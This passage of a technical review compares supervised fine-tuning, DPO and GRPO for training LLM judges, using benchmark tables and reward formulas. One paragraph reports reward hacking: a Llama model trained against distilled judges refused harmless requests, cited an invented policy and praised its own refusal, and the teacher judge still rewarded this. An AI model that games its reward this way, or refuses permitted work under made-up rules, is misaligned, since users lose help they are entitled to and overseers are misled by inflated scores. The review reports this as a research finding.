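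Working this out for each judge gives the last column below.

| Test and judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flips | Single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, start | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| JudgeBench, SFT | 42.9% | 20.0% | 37.1% | 61.4% |
| JudgeBench, GRPO | 52.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 65.3% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, start | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% | 53.4% |
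| ReasoningJudgeBench, SFT | 33.0% | 24.1% | 42.9% | 54.4% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, GRPO | 41.3% | 34.2% | 24.5% | 53.6% |

In single-order accuracy, GRPO gained 0.6 points on JudgeBench and 0.2 on ReasoningJudgeBench, where the SFT judge scored slightly higher than both others. GRPO made the judge flip less, while SFT made it flip more. On ReasoningJudgeBench, about half of the flips GRPO removed became verdicts that were right in both orders, and the other half became verdicts that were wrong in both. Neither method made the judge noticeably better at telling a correct argument from an incorrect one, which is how a reader would naturally understand "4 points more accurate". A steadier judge is still worth having, and there is a good case for counting flips as failures.

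Xu and colleagues suggest two causes for the damage from SFT. One is that the teacher's judgments are unlike anything the student would write itself, so training on them moves the student away from what it already does well. The other is that a student can't surpass its teacher, and the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, belongs to a class of models they consider weak at judging reasoning.

The weak teacher is a problem, but it doesn't simply cap the SFT judge's accuracy, because the researchers removed its wrong verdicts from the training data. They couldn't remove bad reasoning that led to correct verdicts. If Llama judged a difficult pair correctly in three of 20 attempts, the training target was one of those three judgments, and its rationale may have been unsound and reached the right verdict by chance. DeepSeek-R1 was available as a better teacher and scored 74.86% on JudgeBench in the paper's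 results. An SFT arm trained on its rationales would have shown how much of the damage came from the teacher and how much from imitation.

The mismatch in style seems likely to matter more here because CompassJudger-7B already knew how to judge, and SFT could disrupt what it had learned. JudgeLRM's SFT arms started from general-purpose models and improved on both test sets, even though their targets put the score first. The learning rate (the size of each training update) may also have hurt. Xu and colleagues gave SFT a peak rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate for GRPO. They took this common SFT setting from earlier work, but a lower rate might have done less harm to a model that needed only small corrections.

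### The largest gap

The RewardAnything judge receives a principle, such as preferring plain language to jargon, along with a prompt and a list of answers. It writes its reasoning, then a score for each answer and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 such lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. The labels are the consensus of four large models. Their test set, RABench, has 1,002 lists with principles that were not in the training data, and two people checked each list.

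To find out what GRPO contributed, they replaced it with SFT on the same data.

| RABench accuracy | Chat | Code | Safety | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.7 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 66.6 | 71.3 |
| SFT | 59.0 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 62.3 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 81.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 | 81.9 |

This 19.6-point gap is far too large to be explained by the size of the test. SFT lost 9.0 points and GRPO gained 10.6, so RL itself contributed substantially here, unlike in the J4R experiment.

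The SFT arm, however, was probably trained to output only scores and rankings, without written reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe training examples that contain a principle, a prompt, answers, and the consensus scores and ranking, but they don't mention written rationales. Qwen3-8B normally reasons at length before it answers, and SFT on scores and rankings alone would teach it to skip that reasoning. In another experiment, they switched off reasoning in the finished GRPO judge, and its accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 73.9%.

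If the SFT judge did answer without reasoning, 73.9% is the fairer comparison for its 62.3%, but most of the gap remains. Yu and colleagues think that SFT overfits and memorises while GRPO generalises. That is plausible with only 4,000 training lists, but they don't report accuracy on the training data, which would be high if the judge had memorised it. They also don't report how well Qwen3-8B ranked answers with its reasoning switched off before this training. If that score is close to 62%, SFT did little damage beyond suppressing the reasoning.

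In Yu and colleagues' study, GRPO kept a large lead over SFT even with a simpler reward. The original reward was a weighted mix of format checks and measures of ranking quality, which penalized confusing a very good answer with a poor one more than confusing two similar ones. When they replaced it with a reward for exact matches only, accuracy was still 78.2%, about 16 points above SFT. In JudgeLRM, by contrast, the graded reward terms accounted for more than half of the lead.

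### Where rationales won

*SageLM* supports the opposite conclusion. Its judge compares two spoken replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of text answers with scores and reasons from GPT-4. The researchers turned the answers into speech and had another model rewrite GPT-4's reasons as comparisons. They then trained one judge with answer-only SFT, one with rationale SFT and one with GRPO, each for one pass over the data. They repeated this with training sets ranging from 4,000 to 24,000 examples for each of the four qualities.

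In the paper's plotted results, GRPO beat answer-only SFT at predicting the exact score, was about level with it at naming the better reply, and was slightly behind on a more lenient measure that gives half credit when only one side calls a tie. Rationale SFT did best of all. RL's advantage over answer-only SFT therefore nearly disappeared when the judges had to compare replies, which is how people mostly use them.

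GPT-4 wrote the rationales in this experiment when it assigned the scores that became the labels, so they explain each label. That makes them about the best training text there could be for predicting GPT-4's preferences. Llama, by contrast, had to find its own reasons for labels that came from an answer key, which is harder, and it often failed. The SageLM researchers did check the order of the labels in their test set by hand, so the result measures more than how well the student model imitates GPT-4.

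The starting models were also poor judges. When prompted, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose correctly among win, lose and tie only 39% of the time on average across the four qualities, while guessing would score about 33%. (After the full SageLM training, which used far more data, it scored 71%.) A model this close to guessing rarely writes a good judgment for RL to reinforce, so it needs a teacher more. Qwen3-8B started from a much better position in the RewardAnything experiment, since it could already reason and ranked 71% of pairs correctly. This difference probably explains much of why GRPO beat what looks like answer-only SFT by almost 20 points there and barely matched it here.

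The GRPO arm may not have had a fair chance, either. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a true score $s$, both from 1 to 5, its accuracy reward was

$$R_a = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

plus up to 0.5 for format. This pays the judge for getting close to the right number. Suppose two replies deserve 4 and 3. A judge that gives both a 4 collects the full reward for one and most of it for the other (if $\sigma$ is around 2, say), yet it has missed which reply is better. GRPO did best on the measure that its reward targets and less well on the two that involve comparisons, as one would expect. A reward for the correct choice would have made a better test of RL.

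SageLM's learning rate for GRPO is also a concern. It was 0.00001, ten times the rate in J4R and in the 7B JudgeLRM, and the paper describes no search for a better value. The GRPO judge's explanations contradicted its scores in 39 of 100 sampled judgments, which is a sign of trouble. Even a well-tuned GRPO arm would still have had to make up for the missing teacher.

More recent work suggests that some judges don't need a teacher. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu et al. (2026), a different team from J4R's, trained judges called TIR-Judge that can use tools while they reason. One version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned entirely through RL and matched the versions that first learned from a teacher's judgments. This compares RL with and without distillation, so it can't show how SFT alone would have done. Tools may also make a teacher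 less necessary, because a judge that can check a claim itself relies less on a teacher's knowledge. Judges without tools may still need one.

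## Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on rationales

Many recipes for generative judges start with SFT on rationales and then apply RL. This leaves less for RL to improve, because the judge can already reason about a pair of answers. Three research teams scored their judges before and after RL. It usually added less than two points, and the largest gain came on test questions from the same source as the training data.

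### RM-R1, stage by stage

*RM-R1* trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 73,000 preference pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. For the first stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a rationale and verdict for each of 8,700 pairs. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the failed attempt and the correct verdict, then wrote a new rationale that led to that verdict. The 32B model trained on the finished set for one pass.

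The second stage was GRPO on about 64,000 pairs. The judge wrote seven judgments of each pair and received a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. It was prompted to classify each question as reasoning or ordinary chat. For reasoning questions, it solved the problem first and checked both answers against its own solution. For chat, it wrote a weighted list of criteria and compared the answers on those.

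The paper compares this recipe with several kinds of SFT on the same starting model.

| Training | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | 9,000 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Rationale SFT | 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Answer-only SFT | All | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Rationale SFT, then answer-only SFT | All | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
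| Rationale SFT, then RL | All | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

(The first two averages are slightly off. The scores beside them average 76.8 and 79.1.)

The finished judge scores 3.8 points higher than one trained with answer-only SFT on all the data. Rationale SFT on only about an eighth of the pairs contributed 1.8 of those points, and RL added the other 2.0. Even without RL, the judge scored 79.2, above every rival model in the paper's main comparison. The best rival, a 70B scalar reward model, scored 78.8, and GPT-4o scored 77.7.

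Most of the finished judge's advantage over answer-only SFT comes from RMB, where it leads by 7.1 points. It already led by 6.1 points before RL began. Some of that lead may reflect ability that the model lost during answer-only SFT. The paper doesn't give the untrained 32B model's RMB score, but Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger Qwen model, scored 72.3 with prompting alone. If the 32B model started near that score, rationale SFT mostly preserved its existing ability, while answer-only SFT lowered its score by several points.

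The 2.0-point gain from the RL stage also includes the effect of training on about 64,000 more pairs. There was no run of rationale SFT on the full data to separate the two effects. Answer-only SFT gives a rough estimate of the effect of more data alone. Going from 9,000 pairs to the full data raised its RewardBench score by 2.1 points and its RM-Bench score by 0.6, but lowered its RMB score by 1.0. The RL stage raised the same three scores by 2.4, 2.8 and 1.0. The RewardBench gain could therefore easily come from the extra data, while the RM-Bench gain looks more like a real effect of RL.

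One arm continued training after the rationales without RL, using verdicts alone. Its RMB score fell from 72.0 to 65.4, which erased all of the rationales' gain on that benchmark. This suggests that a developer with 9,000 good rationales and a large set of pairs with only labels would do better to use those pairs for RL than for answer-only SFT. RL scored 3.4 points higher on average in this experiment.

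### Skipping the rationales

RM-R1 also tests RL applied directly to the instruction-tuned 32B model and concludes from RewardBench scores that RL alone is insufficient.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Cold-start RL, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Cold-start RL, prompt asks for criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
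| Cold-start RL, full prompt | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Rationale SFT, then RL | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

These numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. With the full prompt, cold-start RL gained 5.0 points over the untrained model, and starting from rationales added only 0.6 more. Nearly all of that 0.6 comes from the easy chat category, where a 3-point gap is about 11 of 358 prompts. The untrained model already scored 95.8 there, so the rationales mainly prevented a loss. On reasoning questions, the cold-start judge did better by 1.1 points. Improving the prompt added 1.3 points, about twice as much as the rationales did.

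RewardBench is also a poor test for this question. The judge trained with answer-only SFT on all the data scored 90.9 on it, level with the best cold start, but was far behind the full recipe on RMB. The paper gives no scores for the cold-start judges on RM-Bench or RMB, the two benchmarks where a difference would be most likely to appear.

Training stability is a better argument for starting with rationales. In the 14B model's cold-start run, the judgments grew steadily longer and the reward dropped sharply near the end, which the researchers think may be overfitting. In the warm-start run, the judgments became shorter and then longer again, while the reward rose smoothly. There is only one run of each kind, so the drop could be due to chance, but a developer who uses a cold start should at least save checkpoints.

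In one example, the two kinds of judge disagreed on a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The cold-start judge chose relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria and preferred a list of 11 symptoms. The warm-start judge gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%, and preferred the other answer, which matched the label. But it dismissed vision loss as untypical of the disease, although damage to the retina is a well-known complication. Rationale SFT had taught the judge to use better criteria, with accuracy first, but had not taught it enough medicine to assess accuracy.

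The rationales can be about tasks other than judging. The researchers also applied RL to models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model, using 800,000 examples of general reasoning and other tasks. These models had not been trained on written judgments before RL.

| Size | Judging rationales, then RL | General reasoning, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| 14B | 77.8 | 79.6 |
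| 32B | 81.2 | 81.5 |

The scores are averages over the same three test sets. At 32B the two routes performed equally well, though one used 8,700 examples and the other 800,000. At 7B the general reasoner scored much lower, mostly because of RMB, where it got 55.1 against 66.4. It was much better at mathematics, with 83.9 against 67.0 on that part of RM-Bench. Training on problem solving evidently helps a small judge with right-or-wrong questions but does little to help it predict which chat reply people would prefer.

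### Gains that come from formatting

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute most of their judges' accuracy gain from RL to fewer malformed outputs rather than better judgment. The judges read one answer at a time and score it from 0 to 9. The larger open model gpt-oss-120b labelled about 164,000 training examples, and its reasoning served as the rationales. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these texts and then trained them with GRPO. Between 5% and 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed after SFT, for instance because the text repeated itself or never ended, compared with less than 1% after RL.

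A hypothetical judge shows how much this can matter. If a share $m$ of its outputs is malformed, if each of those counts as wrong, and if it is right in a share $a$ of the rest, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-m)\,a$$

A judge's measured accuracy can rise without any change in its judgments if fewer of its outputs are malformed. For example, if a judge is right on 90% of its readable outputs and 7.5% of all its outputs are malformed, its measured accuracy is 0.925 × 0.90, or about 83%. If only 1% are malformed, its measured accuracy is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. That gain of almost 6 points is larger than most of the RL gains in this section.

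The same improvement raises the score by only 2.6 points if the evaluation replaces an unreadable verdict with a coin toss. Consistent accuracy is more sensitive to unreadable verdicts, because both orders must yield a readable one. If a judge is right in both orders on 60% of the pairs where both verdicts are readable, its consistent accuracy would rise from 51.3% to 58.8%, assuming that unreadable verdicts occur independently in the two orders.

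The reward that Liu and colleagues used probably pushed RL towards formatting. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a true score $s$ it was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

with −1 for a malformed output. A score that is off by two points still earns 0.95, so a malformed output costs about 40 times as much as a fairly bad score. GRPO's normalisation makes up for this only when every output in the group is readable. Take a group of eight judgments where four scores are exactly right.

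| The other four judgments | Advantage if exact | Advantage if off by two | Advantage if malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All off by two | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Three off by two, one malformed | +0.41 | +0.33 | −2.64 |

In the second group, GRPO reinforces the bad scores almost as strongly as the exact ones. If 5% to 10% of outputs are malformed at random, between 34% and 57% of groups contain at least one malformed output. Much of the early training signal therefore concerned formatting, and the judge could learn to score more precisely only as those failures disappeared.

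RL takes a lot of compute to fix unreadable outputs. One pass of SFT took about 10 hours on 8 GPUs, and the reasoning judges needed two or three passes. The best RL checkpoints came after 100 to 200 steps, which took 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs, so the RL stage used roughly three to eight times as much compute as SFT. Rerunning the judge whenever its output is unreadable would take much less. If failures were independent, one retry would cut a 7.5% failure rate to about 0.6%. Some inputs probably cause repeated failures, so the real improvement would be smaller, but researchers should try retries before reporting a gain from RL.

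Better formatting can't explain every gain. RM-R1 reports that adding a format reward made no significant difference, and attributes this to the distilled model already following the format. The share of malformed outputs would have had to fall by about 2.5 percentage points to account for RM-R1's 2.0-point gain. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report malformed rates, so readers can't check whether it happened.

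### What the teacher's reasoning adds

Liu and colleagues also trained two judges with RL alone. They measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, so a score is not the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | RL alone | Rationale SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.99 | 89.34 |

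The rationales added 0.8 points at 4B and 3.4 at 8B. The larger model gained more, although one might expect the smaller one to need a teacher more. The 8B model may be better able to follow reasoning from a 120B model. The difference between the two sizes could also be noise, because the test has only 738 examples and each result comes from one run.

The amount of reasoning made a large difference at 8B. When gpt-oss-120b used low, medium and high effort to write the rationales, the resulting judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning and scored 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34. All three went through the same two stages, so a judge trained on very short rationales did worse than one trained with RL and no rationales at all. (The medium-effort score equals the RL-alone score to two decimals, which may be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

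The paper gives no score for these judges after SFT but before RL, so the statement about formatting is the only evidence of what RL added. An experiment with pairwise judges at least compares the whole recipe with answer-only SFT, using ordinary accuracy against gpt-oss-120b's choices.

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (answer-only SFT) | 79.8% | 90.0% |
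| With reasoning (rationale SFT, then RL) | 85.0% | 94.8% |

Training added about 10 points in both rows. The reasoning judge led by 5.2 points before training and 4.8 after, so its advantage seems to come simply from writing out its reasoning. Neither distillation nor RL increased that advantage, although both may have been necessary to keep it.

The teacher's reasoning mattered far more when Liu and colleagues used the judges to train other models. Models trained against the RL-only judges collected high rewards from those judges but scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against the distilled judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but their outputs showed that they had learned to exploit the judges. One Llama model refused harmless requests, cited an invented policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. Gpt-oss-120b also scored these responses highly.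 The distilled judges had apparently become so similar to their teacher that an attack on them also worked on it. This difference in behaviour could not be predicted from the gap in agreement, which was only 0.8 to 3.4 points.

### RL without extra data

In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid one problem with the RM-R1 comparison by adding no new pairs in the RL stage. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of about 10,000 human preferences. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judged each pair ten times, and they kept the longest judgment that agreed with the human label. They dropped any pair that QwQ got wrong all ten times, which left about 6,000. They trained the judge on these for five epochs with SFT, then used GRPO with the basic outcome reward.

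They also trained a judge on the short explanations QwQ wrote after it finished thinking. The teacher and the pairs were the same, so comparing the two middle columns below isolates the effect of the kind of rationale.

| Test set | Untrained | SFT on short explanations | SFT on long reasoning | Long reasoning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (same source as training) | 67.47 | 76.14 | 74.86 | 81.53 |
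| HelpSteer3 (related source) | 65.29 | 72.01 | 71.48 | 73.28 |
| RewardBench | 70.95 | 78.26 | 85.44 | 86.35 |
| RM-Bench | 63.79 | 67.51 | 75.19 | 75.06 |

RL added 6.7 points on HelpSteer2, 1.8 on HelpSteer3, 0.9 on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. The results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the two unfamiliar test sets, don't support Hong and colleagues' claim that judges trained with both stages substantially outperform SFT-only ones there. The choice of rationale mattered much more on those sets. Replacing short explanations with long reasoning added 7.2 points on RewardBench and 7.7 on RM-Bench, without RL.

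The gain on HelpSteer2 is probably real. The scores are consistent with a test set of 352 pairs, so 6.7 points is about 23 pairs, and McNemar's test would find that difference significant unless the two judges disagreed on more than about 130 pairs. RL may have taught the judge what these annotators like, which would explain why the benefit fades on other material. Results from another judge in the paper, trained by SFT on the annotators' written reasons without RL, support this explanation. It scored 80.97 on HelpSteer2, two pairs behind the RL judge, but only 67.79 on RM-Bench. A judge could learn the annotators' preferences from either their reasons or their labels.

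A second version of the judge also had to state how strongly it preferred an answer, on a six-step scale. RL improved it by 1.8 points on HelpSteer2, 3.5 on HelpSteer3, 1.3 on RewardBench and 0.4 on RM-Bench. The gains shrink less steadily across the benchmarks than for the first version, but the smallest is again on RM-Bench.

On RM-Bench, RL shortened the first judge's average judgment by 44%, from 3,229 tokens to 1,799, and accuracy hardly changed. On RewardBench the reduction was 37%. Hong and colleagues had fine-tuned the judge on the longest correct judgment for every pair, so it had learned to write more than it needed to, and GRPO removed much of the excess. Training on the shortest correct judgments instead gave lower accuracy on every test set. Fine-tuning on long rationales and then shortening the judge's output with RL therefore seems to be a good combination, even where RL doesn't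 improve accuracy.

### Do the two stages teach the same thing?

If SFT and RL taught a judge different skills, their gains would add up. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek tested every combination of the two in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). (This is a different team from the one that used gpt-oss-120b.) They trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The judge writes down the principles that matter for the question, uses them to criticise each answer, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

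The researchers sampled judgments from existing models to use as rationales for the SFT stage. They discarded judgments that got the label wrong, and also discarded questions that every sample got right, because those questions were too easy. They then ran GRPO with a reward of +1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Their overall score averages RewardBench, RMB and two parts of PPE.

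| | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT on sampled judgments | 66.1 | 68.7 | 2.6 |
| SFT on sampled judgments | 68.8 | 69.9 | 1.1 |

Each stage alone added about 2.6 points. Together they added 3.8, less than the 5.3 expected if they taught separate skills. The two methods therefore largely teach the same thing, and whichever comes second looks less useful. Even the judge in the top left had been trained on general instructions, and without that data the SFT judge's score fell to 63.3.

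The 1.1-point gain from RL applies to greedy decoding. When the judge instead sampled one judgment with some randomness, RL barely changed its score, from 67.8 to 67.9. When it sampled eight and added up the scores for each answer, RL raised the result from 69.3 to 70.6. Voting therefore improved the RL judge by 2.7 points and the SFT judge by 1.5. Liu and colleagues consider this larger gain from voting the main benefit of their method, which is a fair claim for users who can run eight judgments per question.

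Liu and colleagues also tested rationales written by a model that had been given the correct verdict, as o3 was for RM-R1. To get usable judgments of difficult questions, they sometimes told the sampling model which answer was best, and noticed that it then tended to take shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing these hinted judgments from the SFT data lowered performance by 0.8 points, while removing the ones written without a hint lowered it by 1.4. Both kinds of rationale therefore helped, though those written without a hint seem to have been more useful.

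The starting model also affects how much the stages overlap. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models for a related task, deciding whether an answer to a science question is equivalent to a reference answer. The model still reasons before giving a verdict, although it judges only one candidate answer. They started from the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have had no instruction tuning, and used about 14,000 labelled examples.

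SFT alone on short rationales from larger models gave fairly strong results. RL directly on the base model did poorly, while RL on a model that could already reason was competitive. SFT followed by RL did best, particularly across different test sets. Zheng and colleagues present this comparison only in a chart, so the size of each difference is uncertain. RL also made 20 passes through its data, compared with two for SFT, which gave the model far more opportunity to improve.

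Like the weak starting model in *SageLM*, a base model seldom writes a judgment worth reinforcing. The instruction-tuned model behind RM-R1 could write such judgments from the beginning, which is why its cold start scored within a point of the full recipe on RewardBench.

Zheng and colleagues disagree with *Think-RM* about how long training rationales should be. They found that training on complete reasoning traces made outputs much longer without improving accuracy, so they kept only concise ones. The disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. Checking an answer against a reference usually takes a few steps, such as converting units or rearranging a formula. Choosing between two long answers with no reference can mean solving the problem from scratch, which is hard to do in the short rationales that a judge trained only on concise traces has learned to write.

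## Methods between imitation and reinforcement learning

Unlike rationale SFT, outcome RL uses the label to sort right verdicts from wrong ones, learns from both right and wrong judgments, and trains on judgments the current version of the judge has just written. Rejection sampling fine-tuning and DPO have only some of these features, so comparing them with GRPO helps show where the gain comes from. Adding wrong judgments helped in both experiments where it was tested. GRPO then usually did better still, by margins ranging from under one point to almost 12.

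### How each method weights a judgment

All three methods make whole judgments more or less likely. If $o_i$ is one judgment of a pair and $w_i$ is its weight, an update moves the judge's parameters in the direction

$$g = \sum_i w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the judge writes several judgments of each pair, a program discards those with the wrong verdict, and the judge trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. The weight is simply the outcome reward $R_i$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

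$$L_{\text{RS}}(\theta) = -\sum_i R_i \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

This method needs no teacher, but the filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge can assess 40% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the other 60%. It will be right 70% of the time, and 43% of the judgments that pass the filter will be lucky guesses. SFT then trains the judge to imitate the rationales for these guesses as well as the sound ones.

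DPO trains on a correct judgment $o^+$ and a wrong judgment $o^-$ of the same pair. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a frozen copy of the judge from before training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^-)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has separated the two judgments, and $\beta$ sets the scale. In the gradient, the correct judgment has a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the wrong one has the same weight with a minus sign. The magnitude of both weights starts at $0.5\beta$ and shrinks to about $0.05\beta$ when $m$ reaches 3, so DPO updates most strongly on pairs that the judge hasn't yet separated. The loss depends only on the gap between the judgments, so training can lower it by making both less likely, as long as the wrong one falls faster.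 Adding an SFT term for the correct judgment counteracts this.

GRPO weights each judgment by its advantage $A_i$ and samples new judgments at every step. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the positive weights on correct judgments and the negative weights on wrong ones cancel out.

| Method | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Who wrote the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 0 | The judge, before training |
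| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ | The judge or another model, before training |
| GRPO | $A_i > 0$ | $A_i < 0$ | The current judge, at every step |

Negative weights matter less than they seem to when the judgments are fresh. If every fresh judgment had the same weight, the average update would be zero, because the probabilities of all possible judgments must still add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

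Subtracting a constant from all the weights therefore doesn't change the average update. Weights of 1 and 0 push the judge in the same average direction as weights of 0.25 and −0.75, only with more noise. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each pair counts, but not the direction for that pair.)

The argument fails for a fixed set of judgments, because the set is not updated as the judge changes during training. Training on only the correct judgments keeps reinforcing lucky guesses, with no unlucky guesses to offset them. Including wrong judgments should therefore help most when the data is fixed.

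According to *J1*, before GRPO became popular, researchers mostly built judges by prompting, rejection sampling, or DPO on pairs of rationales. Mahan and colleagues used DPO in *Generative Reward Models* (2024).

### GRPO against two rounds of DPO

The largest comparison of DPO with GRPO is between Meta's EvalPlanner and *J1* judges. Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner in 2025 with two rounds of DPO. Some of them then trained the *J1* judges with GRPO on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 from real chat prompts and 5,000 from maths problems. To get a bad answer to a chat prompt, they had a model alter the prompt and then answer the altered version. For maths, they used solutions with a wrong final answer.

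| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 55.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| 8B, DPO | 54.1 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| 8B, GRPO | 59.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| 70B, untrained | 65.8 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| 70B, DPO | 67.9 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| 70B, GRPO | 69.6 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |

FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs of answers and tests whether a judge notices that an answer has broken one of several instructions. Like JudgeBench, it counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

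At 70B, DPO achieved more than half of GRPO's improvement on every test, and on RewardBench it scored half a point higher than GRPO. GRPO's 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench amounts to only 12 pairs, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two judges disagreed on about 30 pairs or fewer. Its 1.7-point lead on PPE is more reliable because PPE is so large. Most of that lead comes from questions with checkable answers, where the DPO judge scored 70.2% and the GRPO judge 72.9%. Neither method made much difference on PPE's human votes, where the untrained model scored 65.9%, the DPO judge 65.6% and the GRPO judge 66.3%.

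At 8B, GRPO clearly outperformed DPO. The DPO judge did worse than the untrained model on PPE and JudgeBench, while the GRPO judge improved on all five tests. GRPO's lead over DPO on JudgeBench is 41 pairs, too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Some of that lead reflects more consistent verdicts when the answers are swapped, but GRPO also led by 5.7 points on PPE, where each pair appears in only one order.

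DPO added 13.5 points on RewardBench at 8B but nothing on PPE. RewardBench's category scores suggest why. On hard chat questions, the DPO judge rose from 46.1% to 84.0%, above the GRPO judge's 80.3%. On ordinary chat, it fell from 92.7% to 85.5%, while the GRPO judge scored 92.9%. Many of the bad answers in the hard category look good but miss what the prompt asked for, as do the bad answers in the synthetic chat pairs. The DPO judge had probably learned to detect that one fault and became worse at ordinary comparisons.

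The GRPO and DPO judges differ in more than the algorithm, though most of the other differences seem unlikely to matter. The GRPO judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues list the larger DPO judge as "EvalPlanner-3.3-70B", with the same JudgeBench score of 56.6, so the 70B judges evidently started from the same model. They also note that EvalPlanner's training data included both orders of each pair, as the GRPO data did.

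The difference in prompts doesn't explain the gap between the GRPO and DPO judges. EvalPlanner's prompt requires an evaluation plan first and then its execution, whereas the GRPO judges could reason more freely. But *J1* also reports an 8B judge trained with GRPO and a plan-first prompt, and it still beat the DPO judge by 2.8 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 14.1 on JudgeBench.

Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation. The team chose its GRPO models by their RewardBench accuracy, which makes those scores slightly too high. For the 8B model, it also tried four strengths of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. There is no comparable account of how much EvalPlanner was tuned.

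Another of the team's tests gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. The main recipe gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while a variant gave wrong verdicts a negative reward. This should make no difference in standard GRPO if unreadable outputs count as wrong, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of rewards into the same advantages. But the variant scored 2.6 points lower on RM-Bench, 2.9 higher on JudgeBench and 6.3 lower on FollowBenchEval.

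This is more likely to be due to chance, although *J1* presents it as a small drawback of negative rewards. If 70B training runs vary as much as these 8B runs, GRPO's 70B leads on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval could also be due to chance. The 8B leads on PPE and JudgeBench are much too large to be due to chance.

### Learning from another model's mistakes

Xu and colleagues also trained a DPO judge to compare with their SFT and GRPO judges. For each training pair, they took one correct and one wrong judgment from the 20 that Llama-3.1-70B had written. The SFT judge was trained only on the correct ones. The scores below are consistent accuracy.

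| CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.14 | 37.69 |
| SFT on correct judgments | 42.86 | 32.97 |
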